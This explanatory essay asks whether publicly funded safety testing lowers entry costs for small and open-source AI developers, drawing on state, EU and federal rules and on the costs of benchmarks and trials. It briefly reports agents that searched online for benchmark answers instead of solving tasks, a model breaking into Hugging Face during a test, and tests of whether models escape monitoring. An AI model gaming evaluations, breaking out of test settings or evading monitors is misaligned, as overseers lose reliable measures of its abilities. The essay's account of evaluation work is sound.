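# Can publicly funded testing lower the cost of entry for small and open-source AI developers?

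## What is the entry-barrier objection, and what is the public answer to it?

Frontier testing measures whether an advanced AI model can do serious harm, and whether its safeguards hold, before or after release. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time. A safeguard is a measure that stops the model or its users from causing a known harm. Developers run these tests, as do government safety institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute. Some lawmakers want to make the tests compulsory.

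The entry-barrier objection is that compulsory testing keeps small developers out because it costs them no less than it costs large ones. Small developers here are firms, university groups and volunteer projects without the revenue or specialist staff of the leading AI companies.

### One test, from task to release

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could break into a company's computer network. Testers build a simulated network of twenty machines and put a protected file on the last one. They give the model a command line and tell it to fetch the file, while a program records how far it gets. An evaluation suite is a set of tasks like this one, with the software and scoring rules needed to run them.

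Testers learn little from one run, since a model that fails with one prompt may succeed with another. So they search for the prompts, tools and amount of computing power that bring out the most the model can do (called elicitation), and they repeat the task with the model's refusals switched off. Suppose the model reaches the file in seven runs out of ten. The developer had decided beforehand that any rate above two in ten calls for strong safeguards, so the testers try to trick the version it plans to sell into the same attack. If they fail, the developer releases the model. If they succeed, the developer can repair the safeguards and test again, restrict access to vetted customers, or hold the model back.

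The second stage matters less for an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A user can remove the safeguards, so the decision depends mostly on the raw score.

### The argument in premises

Somebody has to pay for the simulated network, the testers' time and the computing power. The objection starts there:

1. Testing a frontier model is costly.
2. The cost is largely fixed.
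3. Fixed costs weigh more on small firms than on large ones.
4. So mandatory testing protects incumbents.

A fixed cost stays the same however much a firm sells, so it takes a larger share of a smaller firm's revenue. If testing had a fixed cost of $1 million, a figure chosen for illustration, a company earning $10 billion would spend 0.01% of its revenue on it, a startup earning $5 million would spend 20%, and a volunteer project with no revenue could not pay.

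Premise 3 is therefore arithmetic, and the dispute is about the other two premises and whether the conclusion follows from all three. It follows only if two further conditions hold. The duty must apply to small developers, which depends on where the law sets its threshold. The test must also be expensive compared with a newcomer's other costs, especially the computing power to train a model.

### From the hearings of 2023 to the veto of SB 1047

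In 2023 the large AI companies were asking for rules. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, recalls that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate hearing that regulation was "essential". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) argued in a 2024 Wall Street Journal op-ed that safety was the public argument for such rules, but "the true purpose is to suppress open-source innovation and deter competitive startups". Its main evidence was that none of the 22 members of a new federal advisory board on AI safety and security represented a startup. That July the firm's founders, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024), in *The Little Tech Agenda*, called bad government policy the number one threat to "Little Tech", their name for startups.

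By then the critics had a specific bill to fight, California state senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047. It would have required developers of large frontier models to take precautions including safety testing, safeguards against misuse and monitoring after release (Silicon Republic, *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill*, 2024). Anjney Midha, a partner at a16z, called it a "regressive tax on AI innovation" on the firm's own podcast (*What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, 2024). The phrase restates premise 3, since a regressive tax takes a larger share from those who have less.

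The fullest version of the case is the letter a16z (2024) sent to Wiener that August. According to the letter, a developer would have to produce a safety protocol with detailed testing procedures, an annual review of the protocol, and a report from an outside auditor. The firm wrote that large companies "have armies of lawyers" for this work, while startups would have to hire expensive outside counsel. It added that the field had no standard benchmarks for AI safety, which would make audits hard for both auditors and developers.

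Much of the cost the letter describes is legal work arising from risk statements signed under penalty of perjury, vague definitions and new liability. Free tests would not reduce that cost. The firm also gave no figure for the price of a test. The letter's signatory, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, later wrote with a colleague that courts weighing the costs and benefits of state laws almost never have the data to do it well (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026, *The Evidence Gap*). They were discussing state AI regulation in general, but the entry-barrier objection also lacks such data.

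Other groups made the argument on behalf of their own members. ITPro reported in *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* that the startup accelerator Y Combinator gathered more than 140 companies behind a letter against the bill. The venture capital industry's association, NVCA, wrote in its *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024) that compliance has an "outsized impact" on small teams focused entirely on building a product.

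The objection is strongest for open-source developers. The AI researcher Andrew Ng pointed out in *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* that many contributors have no revenue from which to pay "lobbyists, auditors, and lawyers". The objection is weaker for the startups in a16z's letter. The firm told Wiener that even early-stage AI startups routinely spend more than $100 million on training, and an auditor's bill is unlikely to keep a company with that much money out of the market.

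Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024.

### The complaints of 2026

California has since passed a different law, and New York and Illinois have passed laws too. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says the three laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Startups' complaints have changed with the law. At a roundtable in New York in June 2026, one founder complained of attempts to "use regulation to create a wider barrier of entry", according to Axios' *Startups fear new AI rules will entrench big tech*. But the founders mostly wanted relief from fifty different sets of state rules, and access to frontier models as early as the big companies get it. None of the takeaways Axios published concerns the price of a safety test, although a founder who complained about that would have had a friendly audience, since the event's sponsor, the American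 Innovators Network, campaigns for "little tech".

Access to the rules themselves became an issue in the autumn. The White House finished a framework for voluntary government review of frontier models on August 1 and showed it to selected companies. Smaller and open-source developers were mostly left out (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*), and more than 25 organizations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. It was still secret in early October, when Democrats asked further questions about it (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). The plan in August was apparently to exempt lower-cost open models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*), but an exemption is of limited help to developers who cannot read its terms.

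Then in October, a federal bill drafted by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, leaked. The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, warned that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Safety advocates were angry because they thought the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised revisions, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Both complaints could be right, because a bill can burden startups with paperwork and still do little about a dangerous model.

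### Do incumbents want the rules?

Doubters of the objection point out that incumbents fought hard against mandatory testing in 2024, even though it would supposedly protect them. Meta, Microsoft and Google all sent lawmakers long letters about SB 1047, and The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024) counted the tech giants among the bill's vocal opponents. Opponents also warned that testing requirements could "kneecap startups". The AI Now Institute notes that Altman went from calling regulation essential to lobbying against what it calls a minor safety provision within fifteen months, and that Anthropic first opposed the bill and then gave it only hedged support.

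Little Tech also has large, wealthy advocates. In the 2024 letter, a16z reported over $35 billion in committed capital and stakes in nearly 100 AI developers. *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy* (Johnston, 2026), a hostile survey of the firm's investments, says it has also helped launch a $100 million political fund.

None of this refutes the objection. A large firm may fight a rule that would hurt its rivals more because the rule would still cost it money or expose it to lawsuits. Large firms also want different things. Miller (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models* that Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta joined more than 20 technology companies in July 2026 in urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models broadly. OpenAI and Google signed days later and Anthropic did not, according to Masnick (2026) in *Anthropic Says It's Against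 A Ban On Open Weight Models*, which adds that Anthropic has released no open-weight models. Nearly 200 startups warned that same month that a ban on Chinese open-weight models would hand the market to Anthropic, according to Constantin (2026) in *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*.

The academic term for what a16z suspects is regulatory capture. Wei, Ezell and colleagues define it in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence on policymakers. The entry-barrier objection follows the classic model, dating to the economist George Stigler in 1971, in which incumbents back strict rules, such as licensing, to block newcomers. In later models, capture also includes rules that industry has weakened.

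Wei and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in 17 sessions in January and February 2024, excluding anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. Most of the experts feared weak rules or no rules. The idea that companies use AI policy to affect competition came up in only three sessions, and two of those three experts doubted it. One thought AI companies had no reason yet to use regulation to keep out competitors, because their products were not yet profitable. The other said the idea of a regulatory barrier to entry "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs".

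The first reason is out of date. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, points out that the leading American labs' warnings coincide with growing competition from low-priced Chinese open-weight models, which is when a barrier to entry would benefit those labs. The second reason still holds for anyone training a frontier model from scratch, but not for a university group that spends a few thousand dollars modifying someone else's open-weight model, if the law requires that group to test the result.

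A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to codify what they already do, so that their competitors have to meet that standard while they spend nothing more on compliance. A firm that already employs a testing team loses almost nothing when tests become compulsory. This account of regulatory capture doesn't require a conspiracy, and it fits the companies' behavior better than Stigler's does because it predicts that they will support mild rules and resist demanding ones.

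The experts most often said that companies influence policy through agenda-setting, or steering which problems and remedies policymakers discuss (15 of 17 interviews). Direct advocacy came next (13), followed by influence over academia (10). Most of the experts did not think US policy was already captured.

### Three forms of public provision

The public answer is that small developers cannot easily pay for tests, so somebody else should. It relies on a second distinction, between testing costs that are shareable, meaning they can be paid once and serve many developers, and those that are not. The cost of writing an evaluation suite is shareable, because the simulated network in the example costs the same to build whether one developer uses it or fifty do. The cost of elicitation is mostly not, because testers must repeat it for each new model. If S is the shareable part of the fixed cost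 F, and n developers split it equally, each pays F − S + S/n. If the public pays for S, each pays F − S.

In the simplest form of publicly funded testing, a public body pays for open benchmarks and the software that runs them, and anyone may download both. This challenges premise 1 by making testing cheaper for everyone, including companies that could have paid. The developer still needs people and computing power to run the tests.

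Alternatively, the government can do the testing with its own experts and machines. This challenges premise 3, which assumes that the firm pays, because a fixed cost does not burden a small developer that does not have to pay it. The difficulty is the government's capacity to test. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) commented on a proposal to make evaluation by CAISI, the US government's AI testing center (since renamed CAISSI), compulsory before release. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a model, and developers could go ahead with a release if it missed a deadline. The institute therefore concluded that the requirement would bind developers only as far as the agency's staffing and tools allowed. Such a deadline protects small developers well against a long queue, but it means that some models would be released untested.

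The third form is subsidized access to private third-party evaluators, which are organizations other than the developer that test a model. The government pays part of their fee. If smaller firms get a larger discount, this addresses premise 2, because the price would then rise with the developer's size. A flat voucher would only make tests cheaper, which again addresses premise 1.

Only the first form avoids much duplicated work. The other two mostly shift the cost to taxpayers, although a standing team of government testers can reuse its equipment and experience.

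Governments can combine these forms. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four possible developers of tests: government, government working with contractors, third parties funded by grants, and the AI companies themselves. It favors a market with several kinds of supplier and recommends public tools, accreditation, and help in bringing evaluators and AI companies together.

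Even a16z is open to part of this. In the firm's 2026 podcast *Catching Up on the Current Moment in AI Policy*, its head of AI policy, Matt Perault, said a16z had been thinking about how to make benchmarking resources available to startups. He would accept a "plethora" of benchmarks that startups could run at reasonable cost, with customers drawing their own conclusions from the results. But he calls it licensing if developers must reach a required score before release, and he expects a small group of companies to shape the benchmark in their own favor over time. He has a similar worry about voluntary schemes that offer protection from lawsuits in return for passing, if startups find the process harder than large companies do. Making every test free would not resolve the worry about who shapes the benchmark, because a subsidy does not change who sets the pass mark.

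## When would a testing duty keep a small developer out?

A firm enters a market if it expects to earn more there than it must spend to get in. Let V be the profit an AI developer expects from a new model before it pays for development or testing, and let D be the cost of development. A testing duty adds three costs: B for building the tests, R for running them, and C for all other compliance, such as legal advice and reports to regulators. The firm enters if

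V > D + B + R + C

Without the duty, a small developer would enter if V > D. The duty therefore keeps out only firms whose margin, V − D, is above zero but below B + R + C. Public provision pays for part of B and part of R, but none of C, so it lets some of those firms enter.

### Two invented firms

Every figure in this table is invented. The large firm has revenue of $5 billion a year and the small one $20 million. The duty costs both firms the same, as the entry-barrier objection assumes. The public scheme covers 90% of B and half of R.

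| $ million | Large firm, no subsidy | Large firm, subsidy | Small firm, no subsidy | Small firm, subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected profit (V) | 900 | 900 | 9 | 9 |
| Development (D) | 600 | 600 | 6 | 6 |
| Building tests (B) | 2 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Running tests (R) | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Other compliance (C) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gain from entering | 295.5 | 298.05 | −1.5 | 1.05 |
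| Cost of the duty as a share of revenue | 0.09% | 0.04% | 22.5% | 9.75% |

The testing duty turns the small firm's expected gain of $3 million into an expected loss of $1.5 million, so the firm stays out. The subsidy saves it $2.55 million, which is enough for it to enter. The large firm saves the same amount but would have entered anyway, so giving it free tests adds no competition.

The subsidy changes the decision only for a firm whose margin lies between $1.95 million and $4.5 million. A startup that expected a margin of $10 million would enter without the subsidy, and one that expected $1 million would stay out even with it. If C rises from $1 million to $3.5 million, the small firm stays out even if every test is free. Much of a16z's complaint about SB 1047 was about costs like C.

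The model understates the difficulty for small firms in one respect. It assumes that a firm with a good enough margin can find the cash, but the firm must pay for testing before release, and any profit comes later. A volunteer project with no revenue can enter only if grants and donations cover D + B + R + C.

### Who the laws cover

These calculations don't apply to developers outside the law's scope. Lawmakers mostly set that scope by revenue or by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model (usually written as FLOPs).

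California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses thresholds for both computing power and revenue. It covers frontier developers, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes as those that "trained or initiated the training" of a high-compute model. The developer must itself have used, or intend to use, 10^26 operations, so the law does not cover a group that fine-tunes somebody else's model. A *large* frontier developer also has more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting its affiliates.

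California requires every frontier developer to publish a basic report when it releases a model and to tell the state about critical safety incidents. Only large frontier developers must also write, implement and publish a safety framework, according to the bill digest on CalMatters. The framework must explain how the developer defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses the same two cutoffs, imposes similar duties and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

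The EU AI Act covers smaller models and has no revenue test. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the think tank CSIS, notes that the EU can also designate smaller models directly. The developer of a systemic-risk model must evaluate it, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. The developer must also reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Open-weight developers are not exempt from these duties.

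If a chip rents for $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million, and reaching California's threshold of 10^26 costs about $140 million, before staff, data and failed experiments. The small firm in the table, with $6 million to spend on development, would reach neither. The startups in a16z's letter, which spend more than $100 million on training, could pass the EU's threshold but not California's, so they would face the EU's testing duty and fall outside California's law altogether.

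Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies an existing model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. If they cannot find out how much the original used, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 operations, or about $4.6 million of computing at the rates above. A university group spending a few thousand dollars falls far below that, but so does somebody who strips the safeguards out of an open-weight model at little cost. The rule therefore protects small developers partly by leaving some of the risk uncovered.

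### Duties to publish and duties to test

SB 53 and RAISE mainly require developers to publish information. SB 53, the California law, does not specify a test or a pass mark. A developer describes its own procedures and then has to follow them, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation.

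Stelling and colleagues also show that a company can publish a framework that commits it to little. They scored the frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The criteria are demanding, and a company may do more than its framework promises. Still, a firm that promises little can meet a publishing duty without spending much on B or R, and most of its cost is in C.

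A duty to use outside testers would be more expensive, and legislators have hesitated over it. According to CSIS, the first version of RAISE included the requirement, but the signed text did not. California legislators added it to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it. Both laws now only require developers to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. Illinois made third-party evaluation compulsory in SB 315. The EU requires testing, but the text of the Act does not require a third party to do it.

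The objection that the price of tests keeps small developers out is much stronger against the EU and Illinois rules than against those in California or New York.

### The bills before Congress

Federal law may soon matter more than any of these. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish an evaluation regime for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None of them would override stronger state laws. They differ in who does the testing, which affects who is likely to pay for it:

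- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Independent verification organizations would do the testing. Unless Congress pays their fees, R falls on the developer, and a slow approval delays V as well.
- **The FRONTIER Act**, in Representative Lori Trahan's revised version, also relies on independent organizations but sets no binding federal safety standards.
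- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. This would presumably move some of R to the taxpayer. But models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Liability belongs in C.

Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

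For small developers, the size thresholds in the final text will matter more than who does the testing. Earlier federal drafts tied duties to a developer's size. The Great American AI Act, circulated in June 2026, applied its duty to publish a framework only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to ArcaMax. It also included a voluntary federal testing program, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The original FRONTIER Act of July had duties that varied with the developer's size, and a Republican sponsor, Scott Franklin, said it focused on only "the handful of companies" building the most advanced models (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

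### Are small developers already exempt?

Supporters of mandatory testing often reply that the thresholds already protect small developers, and under the current California and New York laws they are mostly right. If testing costs a hypothetical $4.5 million, a duty that starts at $500 million in revenue would cost a firm at that threshold 0.9% of its revenue, and larger firms a smaller share. That is unlikely to stop a company from entering. The volunteer projects Andrew Ng worried about are well below the threshold.

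But the exemption depends on a compute threshold that looks less and less like a good marker of the frontier. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. They include systems that set new performance benchmarks, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The forum user backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* that the count covers the later stages of training as well as the first. A commenter there thinks that Anthropic's largest models probably did exceed the threshold, which is consistent with Kaplan's "most". Even so, a 10^26 rule would treat many of the strongest models of 2026 as non-frontier models.

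When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he wrote that small models could be "equally or even more dangerous", as quoted in Route Fifty's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025). According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics of the bill feared that a fixed threshold might catch routine development while missing smaller models with more efficient training.

One remedy is to lower the threshold. Anthropic has recommended 10^25 operations since June 2026, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Its co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that the change might affect Anthropic more than most rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. David Sacks, by contrast, said on November 30 that a 10^25 cutoff could impose costs on smaller developers and favor better-funded laboratories, according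 to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He put leading models at roughly 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed cutoff. That figure is too high for most Claude models, according to Kaplan's disclosure four days later.

Sacks is probably right, though, that a testing duty would cover many startups unless it also set a minimum company size. Crossing the 10^25 threshold costs $14 million in computing, which many venture-backed firms could afford, and more will as computing gets cheaper. McCandlish describes Anthropic's proposal as a line for the models of *large* developers, and with a revenue floor of $500 million it would exempt nearly all startups.

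### Why a capability threshold is different

The more ambitious remedy is to regulate a model by what it can do instead of by the number of operations used to train it. McCandlish says rules should consider a model's capabilities as well as the size of its training run. Radar Digital reports that Anthropic's proposal for pacing AI development combines tests of a finished model's capabilities, tests of whether the model can escape monitoring, and a measure of how much AI contributes to building new systems.

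This would be a better guide to danger, but it would be harder for small developers to check whether the law applies to them. A developer can estimate its training compute from its own records and read its revenue off its accounts, but it has to test its model to know whether the model crosses a capability threshold. If the law covered any model that reaches the protected file in the simulated company network in more than two runs out of ten, a startup would have to build or borrow the network and do the elicitation just to learn that it was exempt. Exempt firms would therefore also pay R, and they would pay B unless somebody shared the test.

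Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, also argue that if dangerous properties trigger regulation, developers have a reason not to look for them. They add that such properties are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure, and that experts still disagree about which ones should cause concern. The incentive not to look would be strong for a small firm, because a bad result could cost it more than it earns in profit.

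They propose regulating the company instead. Their sample text covers a developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. No small developer spends close to that much. They also expect this threshold to need less updating than a compute threshold, because the list of leading companies changes more slowly than their models do. Compute is also hard to count, because it is unclear whether to include failed training runs or the computing used to make synthetic training data. Two states could decide this differently, and a firm near the compute threshold would then need legal advice on both states' rules.

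They also don't think that regulating uses would be easier on small firms. Their example is Texas's HB 1709, a 2025 bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments from developers, distributors and business users of AI in fields such as hiring and lending. The bill exempted small businesses, but a small developer's larger customers would still have had to do paperwork before using its product, and some might have decided not to use it. In the entry model, such a rule can keep a firm out by lowering V, even if B, R and C are all zero.

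A company threshold is the best of these options for keeping entry open to small developers, but it fails if a small firm builds something dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, was far smaller than the full o1 but could still outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Their rule would cover o1-mini because OpenAI is a large company, but it would miss the same model from a startup. In 2025 they could reply that frontier systems cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more and came from five to ten American firms. Kaplan's figures weaken that reply a little. However, a final training run is only part of what a leading laboratory spends, and McCandlish says that computing power remains an important foundation for AI research.

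A compromise would exempt small companies from the full duty but screen their more capable models with a cheap test. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that screening costs $50,000 and one model in twenty fails and needs the full $4.5 million process. The average cost is $50,000 + 0.05 × $4.5 million, or $275,000, which the small firm in the table can afford. If the public pays for the screening, nineteen developers in twenty pay nothing for testing. The twentieth, the only one that a safety law has good reason to cover, still faces a $4.5 million cost against a margin of $3 million and would enter only with the larger subsidy.

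## What does it cost to test a frontier model, and which costs can be shared?

The entry model above uses invented prices, but real prices exist for single benchmarks, trials and test runs. Some of these costs arise once for all developers, some once for each developer, and some with every new model.

| Part of the bill | What it pays for | How often somebody must pay |
|---|---|---|
| Designing tasks | Experts' time, software, raw material such as unpublished security flaws | Once for all, until models solve the test |
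| Human baselines | People who attempt the same tasks, for comparison | Once for all |
| Secure facilities | Laboratories, and computers sealed off from the internet | Once for all if developers can send their models there, otherwise once per developer |
| Setting up software | Connecting a developer's models to the tests | Once per developer |
| Computing power | Running the model on the tasks | Once per model |
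| Elicitation | Testers' time, and extra runs with different setups | Once per model |
| Repeated runs | Telling luck from ability | Once per model |
| Expert reading | Checking the records of runs for cheating and faulty tasks | Once per model |
| Reporting | Procedures, then a report on each model | Once per developer, then once per model |

Task design, baselines and shared facilities make up most of B, the cost of building tests. Most of the other rows are part of R, the cost of running them. The public could pay for any row, but developers can share only the costs marked "once for all".

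### Building the tests

A recent result from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) shows how far apart B and R can be. AISI's hardest simulated company network, Zero Energy, has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in, according to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI and the security firm SpecterOps took five months to design, build and secure the network, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards off, then broke into it in all 12 runs. The median run cost $168 in model usage and took 15.4 hours, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for the older GPT-6 Astra.

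The five months of work cost far more than that. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, puts the full cost of a technical employee in the US government at about $350,000 a year. If five such employees had worked on Zero Energy full time (five is a guess), their labor would have cost about $730,000, as much as 4,300 median runs.

Biology tests are in the same range. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, puts the cost of LAB-Bench, a set of questions about laboratory research, at $2.9 million. It estimates $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test.

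Testers also need to know how well people do on the same tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) relied on paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who earned bonuses for finishing and for finishing fast. Staff recorded the professionals' screens and voices and checked the recordings for cheating. About 460 attempts yielded 286 usable successes. Collecting these results is slow and expensive, but testers can reuse them for the next model.

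The material needed to build a test can cost more than the labor. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Chris Canal, who runs the third-party evaluator EquiStamp, described a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, one that would require models to find and exploit serious unpublished software flaws. Canal said that to build it responsibly, his firm would have to buy information about such flaws on the exploit market, where each costs $50,000 to $100,000 and the Russian and North Korean governments bid up the price. Forty flaws would cost $2 million to $4 million, and each would lose its value as a test once it became public.

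Many developers could share that benchmark, but publishing it would be unsafe, so a trusted body would have to hold it and run the tests. A trusted body would also have to run some shared test facilities. Axios reports that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, during a safety test. A startup that ran dangerous tests on an ordinary rented server would risk a similar incident.

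The savings from sharing also depend on how long a test stays useful. If a suite costs $3 million, each developer's share is $100,000 if 30 use it before it goes out of date, but $600,000 if only five do. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote of the Zero Energy range, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." METR notes that models seem to beat most biology benchmarks within months.

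Small developers have less reason than the leading companies to worry about tests becoming too easy. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the Zero Energy network, so the network can still be used to check whether a weaker model has reached a dangerous level. Even after the best models solve a test, a public body could keep using it to screen other models.

### A trial with human volunteers

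Benchmarks cannot show whether a model helps an amateur do physical laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports an experiment that tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading AI models. Both groups worked on tasks that model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence.

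The trial ran for eight weeks, with 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory equipped for moderately hazardous biological material. It needed an ethics board's approval, safety training, hourly pay for the volunteers, and a system that kept assessors from knowing who had used AI. METR puts the cost at $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per volunteer, and says a team of four worked on it for more than a year.

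The trial was inconclusive despite that spending. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. They later calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A more conclusive trial would need more people, more time or easier tasks.

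METR argues that most of the cost is fixed, since adding another model is simple once the volunteers are in place. It suggests that AI companies pool their money or that safety institutes run the trials. Pooling has already begun. One of this trial's two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

But the volunteers could choose among models from three companies, so the trial measured the effect of having access to all of them. Testing one startup's model would require a separate group, and the trial plan called for about 75 people per group. At an illustrative wage of $25 an hour, their pay alone would come to nearly $300,000. Pooled trials are therefore better for showing what AI in general can help a novice do than for establishing that a particular product is safe.

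These trials are also too slow to decide individual releases. Four new frontier models came out while this trial was running. METR proposes running about two trials a year to check whether the faster benchmarks are still accurate. Companies would release models without waiting for the results, then tighten the safeguards if a trial turned out badly. METR concedes that this approach fails for releases that nobody can take back, which include every open-weight model.

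### Running the tests

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) gives the largest public account of running costs. The team spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, covering nine models and nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service, or less than $2 a run and about $4,400 a model. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) found a median cost of about $800 to test a single agent (a model plus the software that lets it use tools) on eight such benchmarks.

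None of those benchmarks measures whether a model can do serious harm. Benchmarks with longer tasks cost more to run. In PaperBench, for example, an agent must reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. One evaluation costs about $9,500, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). About $8,000 of that covers the agent's model usage, and $1,320 covers grading by another AI model. A stronger grader would raise the grading cost from $66 to about $830 per paper, roughly twice the cost of the agent's attempt.

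**Elicitation** multiplies these costs, because testers have to try several setups and a more expensive one is not always better. On GAIA, a test of research and reasoning, one agent cost $2,828 to run and got 28.5% right, while another cost $1,686 and got 57.6% right. A tester who tried only the first would have badly underestimated what current models can do.

Open-weight developers have more methods to try when testing their models. OpenAI's safety framework, which Stelling and colleagues quote, calls for tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses requests, using the best available supporting software. If the company will release the weights, the framework also calls for fine-tuning, or further training, because outsiders could do the same. Under the framework, any single round of elicitation gives a lower bound on what the model can do.

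**Repeated runs** also multiply the cost. The $40,000 paid for one run of each combination of agent and benchmark. Eight runs of each would cost about $320,000, and eight PaperBench evaluations of one agent would cost more than $75,000. Repetition matters because results vary. On one customer-service benchmark, the success rate fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed eight times in a row.

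For dangerous abilities the concern is reversed, since an attacker may need to succeed only once. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* gives the example of a model that succeeds in 1% of runs at $1 each, so an attacker could expect a success for about $100. Testers would need about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success at that rate, since 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ is roughly 0.95. At Zero Energy's median price, 300 runs would cost about $50,000.

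Testers can save money by ending tests early. AISI describes a method that keeps sampling where the result is still uncertain and stops once it reaches a precision chosen in advance. It would save the most on models that clearly pass or clearly fail.

**Expert reading** of test records is harder to economize on. Kapoor and colleagues used AI to help examine the records of their runs and found problems that raw scores would not have revealed. Some agents had searched online for a benchmark's answers instead of solving the task, and one agent's software had a serious bug, which they discovered only after paying for the tests that used it. IFP says evaluators have to comb through hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to see whether it failed because the question was faulty. A small developer can rent computing power by the hour, but it may not know anyone who can do this reading.

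### Why cheap tests understate risk

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and providers charge by the token. Most tests end a run when it reaches a token limit. AISI warned in *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) that such limits make models look less capable than they are, and that the error is largest for the newest models.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) provide the main evidence in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine, cybersecurity and general expert knowledge, with five runs per task in each setup. On the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, they raised token limits to between ten and a thousand times the usual level. Models could also submit new answers after a failed one. The team did not tailor its methods to any benchmark,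 so a determined user might get better results from the same models.

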